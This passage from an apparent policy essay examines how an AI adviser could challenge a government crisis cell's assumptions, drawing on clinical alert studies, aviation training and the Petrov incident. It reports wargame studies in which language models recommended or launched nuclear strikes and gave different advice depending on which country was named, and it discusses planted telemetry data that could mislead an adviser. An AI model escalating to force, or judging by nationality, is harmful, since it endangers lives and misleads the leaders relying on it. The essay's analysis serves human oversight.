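Advisers also help leaders decide what has happened. In August 1964, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers spent hours trying to determine whether North Vietnam had attacked the destroyer USS Maddox a second time. Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and historians now generally agree that the second attack never took place.

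Given these findings, an AI adviser's challenge should be presented by someone with no policy to defend, such as the official who runs the crisis cell. A hawkish defence minister might understate a message that weakens the case for a strike, and a dovish foreign minister might understate a report that an apparent accident had been an attack.

### A human sponsor or a direct line

A sponsor is a named person who presents the adviser's challenge and makes sure somebody deals with it. The role needs a person because software can't catch a minister's eye or notice that everyone has moved on. On the Vincennes, a sponsor's job would have been to ask what the crew was going to do about the call of "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft).

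People may also trust a sponsor more than a machine, as doctors did when hospital pharmacists filtered drug alerts. A sponsor can answer questions, and may know things the adviser doesn't. According to Oren, Zeira complained that Meir hadn't told him about her secret diplomatic contacts with Sadat and the American government. A crisis cell will also have secrets it doesn't give its software, and a sponsor with the right clearance can point out when a challenge overlooks one.

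A sponsor, or a chain of them, may keep sound challenges from the leader. In the earlier example, the adviser checked 1,000 premises and raised 18 sound challenges and 98 wrong ones. If three officers in turn must pass each challenge upwards, and each passes on 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the wrong ones, about nine sound and six wrong challenges reach the leader. The share that are right rises from 15% to about 60%, but half of the sound challenges never reach the leader.

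Now suppose that the officers share the leader's premise and can't tell sound challenges from wrong ones, so each passes on 40% of both kinds. Only one of the 18 sound challenges reaches the leader, along with six wrong ones. The officers have stopped nearly all the warnings, but the share that are right is still 15%. Something like this seems to have happened in Israel in 2023, although nobody knows how many wrong warnings the officers there stopped.

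Direct access avoids this loss, but it also lets every wrong challenge reach the leader. Agencies that feel bypassed may stop cooperating, as Israel's agencies threatened to do with the prime minister's adviser.

The crisis cell should use both routes for challenges urgent enough to interrupt the meeting, with the message appearing on the leader's and the sponsor's screens at the same time. The sponsor would read it aloud and could add a comment, including "I think this is wrong", but could not edit it or hold it back. Lesser doubts would still go to the duty officer, because losing a few of them does less harm.

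### Who may switch the adviser off

Zeira could leave the listening devices off, and his own theory gave him a reason to. Officials should therefore not control whether an AI adviser is switched on if it might dispute their estimates.

The head of government should be able to mute the AI adviser, since software has no right to an elected leader's time. A technical officer should also be able to suspend it if it malfunctions or an enemy may have tampered with it. In either case, the screen should show that the adviser is off, who ordered this and when, so that ministers don't mistake its silence for agreement.

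The company that supplies the model could also cut off access to it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's attempts to limit how the military used Claude, and then increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight. A government should agree on such limits with its supplier before a crisis and keep a second model ready.

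### Who has to reply

Whoever is responsible for the premise should have to reply to the challenge. In the patrol ship case, this is the intelligence chief who told the cell that a submarine had attacked. The chief would have five minutes to accept the challenge, dispute it with specific evidence, or name who is checking it. If no reply came, the sponsor would tell the cell that the challenge was still unanswered. The head of government would have to respond personally only before ordering a strike.

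Asking for evidence or a name should prevent the empty replies that doctors give to drug alerts. It also gives a better answer to the American manager's question from 1974, because asking leaders to make one phone call is more useful than asking them to worry.

Britain has approached the problem mainly through culture. In 2016, the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, concluded that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with more certainty than the evidence justified. The Ministry of Defence responded with *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for people who plan and run military operations. It encourages staff to offer "reasonable challenge" and leaders to welcome it.

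This is good advice for a human staff, because a junior official may keep quiet out of fear. It does less for an AI adviser, which isn't afraid to speak but can't insist on an answer. An invitation to challenge is also hard to enforce, since an inspector can't measure how open-minded a general was on a given night but can easily check whether there was a reply.

### What to record and who answers for ignoring it

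The record should include the challenge in the adviser's words, when it reached each person, the evidence, the reply, and the private estimates before and after. Wilson's 1975 proposal had a simpler version, in which the devil's advocate and the officer in charge would report in writing whenever a mistaken estimate could do very serious damage.

The 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, shows how little outsiders can conclude without such a record. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, whose Maven system the military used to select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India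 reported in September.

The public therefore doesn't know who gave the warnings, how specific they were, or whether anyone who could have stopped the strike saw them. A person may well have approved the strike, but witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI leaves people so little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

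A record can also make warnings worse, because people who expect blame learn to protect themselves. Most of the people the Agranat Commission recommended removing after the 1973 war were intelligence officers. Zeira's successor soon had to judge whether Syria would attack, and according to Oren he gave Dayan "18 options" so that nobody could accuse him of optimism. Amos Yadlin, a later director of Aman, said in 2013 that the trauma had made its analysts hesitant and overcautious. An AI developer who feared similar blame could build an adviser that mentions every possibility. Reviewers should therefore give no credit for a warning that the adviser buried in a long list.

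Inquiries also need independence and political support. Hanauer and Connell noted in 2024 that Israel's prime minister had refused to set up an independent commission like Agranat's. Roll reports in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) that the army published its own review in February 2025. Earlier Israeli reviews led to no far-reaching reform, which Roll attributes to resistance within the agencies and politicians' lack of resolve.

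A named office also has to be responsible for the adviser itself. Kane and Chaudhry point out that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, but neither specifies which office must ensure this nor provides money for it.

Leaders should not be punished just for rejecting a challenge that later proves sound. That would push them to accept every challenge, including the wrong ones, and hindsight makes any warning look clearer than it was. A head of government who considers the fire alarm, gives a reason for still believing in an attack and turns out to be wrong should answer to voters for that judgement, as for any other. Officials should face discipline for withholding a challenge, altering it or failing to reply to it. An officer who kept the accident message from the cell should be disciplined even if it turns out that a submarine sank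 the ship.

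## Training leaders and staff before the crisis

A rule giving the intelligence chief five minutes to reply to a challenge will do little good if the chief first learns of the rule during the crisis. People need to practise replying, and they need enough experience with the adviser to judge when to believe it. Much of the hospital evidence is about clinicians dismissing warnings. Two warning systems, one in hospitals and one in primary care clinics, got a better response after the people introducing them put a lot of work into preparing staff.

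### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors patients for sepsis at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland. Its alert is an icon beside the patient's name, which doesn't interrupt anyone. A clinician who opens the alert sees the measurements behind it, with stars beside the most important ones. The clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives.

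*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years, and that clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of them, and on 73% within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system using the Epic sepsis model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023.

Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they answered. They confirmed 71% of those for patients who turned out to have sepsis and, judging from the counts, only about 25% of the rest. That gap is much wider than in Berger and colleagues' pooled experiments, where people switched to 34% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. But many of the clinicians probably suspected sepsis already, so confirming an alert didn't always mean changing their minds.

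Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than that of the others, after adjustment for how ill they were.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow confirmation. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert about a patient with sepsis if the usual symptoms were missing, or if it came in the evening or at night. Patients with a quick confirmation may therefore have done better because they had clearer symptoms, a less busy ward or a more attentive doctor. Adams and colleagues could adjust only for differences they had measured. Switching the alerts on for some patients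 at random would have dealt with the unmeasured differences too.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals to find out why clinicians used TREWS. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits. They had still come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or a department head recommend it, and reading about how its developers had tested it. They also valued being able to question the developers, who attended staff meetings and changed the system in response to complaints. After early feedback, for example, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ failure that a doctor could verify.

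These views come from people who had used the system for at least six months at a hospital where it was already popular, and some of the researchers had helped build it. Still, most of what the clinicians described happened when they were not making a decision and had time to think. A crisis cell won't have that time once a ship disappears, so its members would have to meet the developers and see the test results beforehand.

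Henry and colleagues also asked what would persuade clinicians to act on an alert before they could see any symptoms. One suggestion was having dismissed an alert and later learned that the patient had sepsis. A head of government can safely learn that way in an exercise, but not in a real crisis.

### Coaching clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes at each stage of a visit, such as the diagnosis or the choice of medicines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer may open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up warning before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

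*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. In total, 57 clinicians had access and 49 worked without it. The model also silently checked the second group's notes, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors then graded notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

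In the main seven weeks of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees took part in it.

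At first, making clinicians acknowledge pop-up warnings changed very little. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of some part of the visit still produced a red warning. In the first weeks, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings.

Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a "champion" to explain the tool and coach colleagues. Teaching sessions covered real cases in which acting on a red warning had improved a patient's care. Each clinician also saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

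Coaching was not the only change that could explain this. Around the same time, engineers cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds and made the warnings appear more reliably, and Penda rewrote the model's instructions to remove irrelevant warnings. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of coaching. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, compared with 13% after coaching began, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Coaching also didn't help everyone, since the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end.

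The coaches also had to get clinicians to write their notes earlier. Some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so a red warning came too late. In earlier testing, clinicians had found it uncomfortable to take back advice they had already given a patient. A minister who has already phoned three allies about an attack would find it much harder to take back what they said. Training for a crisis cell should therefore cover both how to read the adviser's message and what to postpone until it arrives.

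Governments shouldn't copy Penda's scorecard, though, because ministers scored this way would learn to give in to the adviser. Across both groups, the doctors found no serious treatment error in 32% of the visits in which clinicians left treatment in red. Many of those clinicians were probably right not to change anything, but a scorecard that rewards a low left-in-red rate counts those decisions against them.

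### The randomised trial of 2026

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a larger test of AI Consult that mainly examined whether patients did better. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

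The clinicians with AI Consult did keep better notes and record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that finding in its headline. Michigan Public (2026) also describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch what proved to be a heart defect. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child "would have just gone home".

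The trial's most useful figures for a crisis adviser come from an expert panel's review of 1,000 red warnings, which clinicians had to look at. The panel rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%.

Penda added no incentives for using the tool in this trial. People may stop following warnings when the coaching stops, but the two studies measured the response differently, so their rates aren't comparable. The trial also started in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI Consult had probably spent the previous 11 weeks using it. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red warnings, and the share of visits that began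 with one fell from 45% to 35%. If those habits lasted, they would have narrowed the gap between the groups in the trial.

### Can West Point's results be credited to training?

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians did, and Defense One links this to the academy's teaching. West Point had made "The Human and the Machine" its special academic theme for 2024–25, and the cadets took part in the experiment in May 2025. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests training against automation bias "could be effective".

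"Could" is the right word because selection and the three years between the surveys may explain part of the gap. Nobody tested the cadets before the themed year, so nobody knows whether they improved. A better study would randomly assign cadets to take a course on AI now or next term, and test both groups between the two terms.

Such a study should also check whether the course makes people better at accepting sound corrections. The cadets seem to have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them. Teaching them to be more suspicious could help them reject wrong advice but also lead them to reject even more correct advice.

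### Making the model fail in front of trainees

Wilcox and Metcalf, at the US Army War College, advise the army to "break models in training" before using them to plan operations. They want planners to watch a model fail because they think a general warning about its limits won't have the same effect. They reason that a model does best when events resemble its training data, but an enemy will try something new. Their advice rests on the two exercises of July 2025, and they haven't tested whether watching a model fail changes what planners do later.

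A training session that shows only the adviser's failures could teach a crisis cell to ignore it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it do better than a person.

A demonstration would be more useful if it taught trainees what causes failures. Trainers could run the patrol ship case twice, once with the maintenance records and once without. Without them, the adviser would have no information about the fuel leak and would give an attack a higher probability. Trainees would learn to ask which records the adviser had, a question that is just as useful when the adviser is right.

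The Command and General Staff College already teaches students to question an AI's output. According to Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, students and faculty had two hours of instruction on how to write prompts and when to override the output before a one-day wargame with AI. One student said the most valuable lesson was not to accept the AI's first answer. The college would do well to add an exercise in which the students' first answer is wrong and the AI correctly disputes it.

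### What airlines teach about speaking up

In December 1978, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two men in the cockpit mentioned the falling fuel level, but neither insisted that he land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended training crew members to be assertive and captains to involve their crews in decisions.

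Airlines developed these ideas into crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question one another and divide up the work. It includes graded assertiveness, in which a person starts with a question and becomes more direct until somebody deals with the concern. One version has four steps, called probe, alert, challenge and emergency. These steps would suit the sponsor who presents the adviser's challenge in a crisis cell.

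| Step | What the sponsor could say about the patrol ship |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Do we know whether the seabed sensors were working?" |
| Alert | "There was a fire alarm 11 minutes before the ship went silent. An attack doesn't explain that well." |
| Challenge | "Prime Minister, nobody has answered the accident report. I recommend that we hold the strike until the sensor station calls." |
| Emergency | "I am starting the two-minute hold. You can lift it by saying so." |

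Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges assumes that the colleague at the controls is incapacitated and takes over. Hospitals teach a milder version, in which staff state a concern twice and then go to someone more senior. A sponsor can't take a decision away from an elected leader, so the equivalent here is to start the short hold before a strike.

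The sponsor should repeat a challenge that the cell has not answered, but the adviser should not repeat one that the cell has considered and rejected unless the adviser has new evidence. On the Vincennes, the captain's raised hand seems to have been taken as an answer to the call of "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). An officer trained in the two-challenge rule would have called again and added that the aircraft was climbing.

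The evidence that this kind of training changes behaviour is fairly good. Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001) and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better afterwards. The reviewers could not establish that the training prevented accidents, which are too rare for most studies to measure.

Studies of anaesthetists deal more directly with challenging a superior. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues put 40 trainees through a simulated operation, taught them the rule in a debriefing, and ran another simulation. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively the second time, although practice alone might explain some of that. A later randomised experiment by Raemer and colleagues found that experienced anaesthetists who had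 attended a workshop on speaking up did no better in a simulation than those who hadn't. A single class may be too little to change habits formed over years, which most ministers and generals also have.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

People can learn when to trust an adviser only if they find out when it was right. In a crisis, they may not find out for months, if ever, and by then many other decisions will have affected the outcome. If divers reached the patrol ship six weeks later and found that its hull had burst outwards, few in the cell would remember what the adviser had said in minute four.

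Players often blamed the wrong adviser in Parakh and Feigh's naval game, and the final score was also a poor guide to the quality of the advice. The researchers used badly trained advisers in the easiest games and well-trained ones in the harder games, so a player could score well despite bad advice or poorly despite good advice. They also displayed any negative score as zero, which hid how badly a player had lost.

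Immediate feedback can also mislead if it reports only the outcome. A leader who thought an attack 90% likely should lower that estimate to 69% after the fire alarm. About seven in ten such cases would still turn out to be attacks, and if trainers announced only the outcome each time, leaders would conclude that fire alarms don't matter. Trainers should also show the estimate that the evidence supported at the time, and praise someone who moved from 90% to 69% even if a submarine did sink the ship.

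The order of training cases also matters. Parakh and Feigh cite research in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion relied on the system more, and showed more automation bias, than people who first saw a wrong one. A new minister whose first session begins with the adviser catching three mistakes may trust it too much for a long time afterwards.

### A short programme for the crisis cell

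The following programme draws on all of this, but nobody has tested it as a whole. In the first hour, the cell would meet the developers, see the adviser's test results, including its false alarms, and watch the patrol ship case with and without the maintenance records. Staff would then work through 24 cases of about ten minutes each.

| Cases | The premise is | The adviser | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
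| 8 | False | Disputes it with evidence that survives a check | Check, update, and change the plan if the new estimate calls for it |
| 8 | True | Disputes it with evidence that fails a check | Check, then hold firm |
| 4 | True | Stays silent | Carry on |
| 4 | False | Stays silent | Notice the gap in the evidence without help |

In one of the unsound challenges, the fire alarm might have come from another ship or from a drill the day before. Trainees could find the error with one phone call, so the cases would reward checking rather than guessing. The silent cases are there because people may take a blank screen as confirmation.

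Trainers should tell everyone that half of the challenges are wrong, and that this proportion is only for practice. Otherwise, leaders could expect a real adviser's challenges to be right half the time, when the true rate might be only 15%, as in the earlier worked example. A second set of cases with far fewer sound challenges would help people judge the evidence instead of relying on a remembered rate. Different trainees should also see the cases in different orders.

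Before and after each challenge, trainees would privately enter how likely they think the premise is to be true. They would then practise the three permitted replies aloud: accepting the challenge, disputing it with evidence, and naming who will check it. The trainer would immediately reveal whether the premise was true, what estimate the evidence supported, and which system had made each claim.

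Each person would get separate scores for sound and unsound challenges. With eight cases of each kind, one lucky guess changes a score by 12.5 percentage points. Trainers could use the scores to start a conversation with a trainee, but they are too imprecise for ranking ministers or deciding who sits in the cell.

The head of government has to take part in the training. Captains train alongside their crews because teaching a first officer to speak up does little good if the captain has never practised listening. If an aide plays the leader every time, the staff will get used to someone who is probably more patient than the real leader. The leader could join for six of the short cases and one full 40-minute exercise, which would take less than two hours in total. At least one exercise should start in the middle of the night, because real crises can begin at any hour and tired people may handle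 challenges differently.

Skills like these fade quickly without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined earlier studies in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998) and found that after more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower, so a person who was average at the end of training would do worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) found that airline crews' support for the ideas behind crew resource management also declined over time, even with refresher courses.

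No study shows how often to hold refreshers on premise challenges, but one session at the start of a four-year term is clearly too little. Two short refreshers a year seem a reasonable start, with extra sessions when a minister changes or the developer replaces the model, because a new model may make different mistakes. The cases also need to change each time. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, warn that officers who know how an exercise works may learn to succeed in it instead of learning to adapt. For example, a cell that had seen the patrol ship case three times would call it an accident without first checking the telemetry.

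## Guarding against a challenge that is wrong

Suppose a submarine did sink the patrol ship, and the accident message is wrong. With clear wording, a sponsor who reads it aloud and a well-trained cell, that message will reach the head of government as quickly as a sound warning would. People switch to a machine's wrong answers about one time in five, and explanations did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. The cell therefore needs its own way to catch a bad challenge in the few minutes it has.

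### Old data, planted data and copies that agree

The simplest source of error is old information. If the crew repaired the fuel leak a week ago and nobody closed the entry, the adviser will count a leak that no longer exists, and its conclusion could be wrong even if its reasoning is faultless. Showing the date of each record next to the claim would help an officer see which records to check by phone.

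Planted data is harder to catch, and a rival that has sunk a ship has every reason to make the loss look like an accident. The earlier calculation assumed that a fire alarm precedes 40% of accidental losses and 10% of losses to attack. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker would also slip a false alarm into the ship's telemetry. An alarm would then appear in 28% of attacks (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the odds of an attack become:

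9/1 × 28/40 = 6.3/1

That is about 86%, whereas the same alarm previously lowered the leader's estimate to 69%. The leader who would strike above 85% could now go ahead, although nobody has shown that the alarm was false. A text message that a sailor sent home about the fire would show that the fire was real and bring the estimate back to about 69%.

A government might also ask a second copy of the adviser to check the first, but a copy of the same model reading the same files will tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, one adviser's objection took a leader from 90% sure to 50%. If a second adviser with the same record but independent errors also objected, the leader should drop to 10%. If the second adviser's errors match the first's exactly, its objection adds no information and the leader should stay at 50%.

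Using a model from another company may help less than hoped. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models from 2025 and early 2026 a game in which a nuclear power could destroy a defenceless opponent and win at once. Five of them, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, launched in at least 68% of runs in every version of the game, including versions where they were already winning. A leader who consulted all five would usually have heard nearly unanimous advice to launch. Launching was guaranteed to win and the instructions mentioned no victims, so the models may have agreed only because they all took the instructions literally. A crisis cell that asked five systems the same loaded question could get the same kind of agreement.

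### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Models can also lean towards or away from force before they see any evidence. The best-known test is a tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from December 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

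At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. A model's action ended up as all-out nuclear war three times. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often nuclear strikes occurred. It covers every action from a limited strike upwards, including two that are threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

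The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and gaining enough territory won the game. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required nuclear action. Refusing to make concessions is partly a sensible strategy under such rules.

Random accidents pushed the results further in the same direction. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one, and it never substituted a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of these accidents and notes that they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action.

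The rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar wargame but let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect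 that the escalation comes from the training texts, since strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. They also stress that such games provide evidence about models but little about how human leaders behave. A government choosing an AI adviser needs that evidence about models.

The models' predictions matter more for a premise challenge than their launches, because an adviser's answer to "was this an attack?" depends partly on how aggressive it predicts the rival will be. On Payne's scale, where all-out war scores 1,000, GPT-5.2's predictions of its rivals' aggression were on average 43 points too low, while Gemini 3 Flash's were 55 points too high. Claude Sonnet 4's were off by only 6 points. If those biases carried over to the patrol ship case, an adviser built on GPT-5.2 would be too ready to suggest an accident, and one built on Gemini 3 Flash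 would be too ready to accept that it was an attack. But the rivals in Payne's games were other models, so the biases may differ considerably in size with real governments.

Deadlines may also change a model's answers. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed in their stakes, so Payne can't fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. Still, when the cell asks the adviser what happened to the ship, it has no reason to mention how many minutes are left.

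### Which country is asking

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which makes the Donovan system, have tested models on many more short questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models from 2024 what a country should do in 400 scenarios, with different countries swapped into the same text. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, all the models were more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so.

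A newer paper, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026 on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and almost all of those answers recommended only a threat. The average was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. That looks like the reverse of the leaning in the earlier benchmark, but the two benchmarks used different models and covered different kinds of force.

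Neither benchmark has correct answers to compare against, so a difference in advice between countries isn't necessarily a mistake. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use in its doctrine, and advice that takes this into account may sensibly differ for Pakistan. Jensen and his colleagues also didn't have human experts answer the same questions for comparison.

Their most useful finding for a crisis cell is that the models often contradicted themselves. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers matched for only 43% of questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser should therefore run its premise query several times and show the spread. If five runs put the chance of an attack at 30%, 35%, 70%, 75% and 90%, the cell should ignore the average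 and treat the challenge as a reason to check the evidence.

A model can give the same answer on every run and still have poor judgement, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, giving the same answer in all five runs for 72% of questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers.

There is much less evidence on the models of late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's side, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country, and in 27 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus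 5.5, although the same company makes all three, so a government has to test the exact model it plans to use.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating each question, shuffling the options and varying the country. For the patrol ship, staff could ask the adviser to assess the same telemetry with the two countries' names swapped. If its estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 69% to 40%, the estimate depends heavily on the names. Some of that may be justified, because one country may be more likely to attack, but the adviser should have to say so and give its evidence.

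### Instructions that make a model more cautious

Simple changes to a model's settings and instructions can make it much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had copies of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran every version ten times.

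| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Write down how to balance objectives and risks before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
| Turn the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write down ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of about 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower claim. They tested one small model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that never responded to an invasion would get an excellent score.

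The instruction that worked best, to think of ways to de-escalate, would be a bad choice for a premise adviser. Following it before estimating the chance of an attack would probably push the adviser's estimate towards an accident, whether or not a submarine was there. The instruction belongs in a separate query about responses, after the adviser has given its estimate. Turning down a model's randomness would make it repeat the same answer more often without making that answer more accurate.

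Even the language a model reasons in can affect its decisions. In a game Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to think in English and in 37% when he told it to think in Japanese. The prompt was otherwise the same and in English both times. Developers should therefore fix the adviser's instructions and test them on both attacks and accidents before a crisis, because an aide who rewords them during one may change the answer without knowing it.

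### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Relations between the two countries were very tense, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

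In this case, a person challenged a premise that came from a machine. Petrov asked what else he should be seeing if the report were true. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radar, which worked separately from the satellites, had detected nothing. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had doubts about it.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose Petrov thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely when the siren went off. If one real first strike in 50 would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds of an attack fall from 1:1 to 1:25, a probability of about 4%. These figures are made up, and Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He is famous because he was right, so his case can't show that officers should generally distrust warning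 systems. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had passed the alarm on as genuine.

Petrov's question applies equally to a machine that reports an accident. If a fire burned on the patrol ship for 11 minutes, the crew had time to call for help, but nobody heard from them. An officer with his habits would ask the adviser to explain that silence before accepting the rest of its message.

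### Four checks in the time available

The cell can turn these lessons into a short procedure whose steps different people can carry out at the same time. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Check | For the patrol ship | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the raw evidence | An officer opens the fire alarm's log entry and checks its time, its source and how it reached shore | 1 minute |
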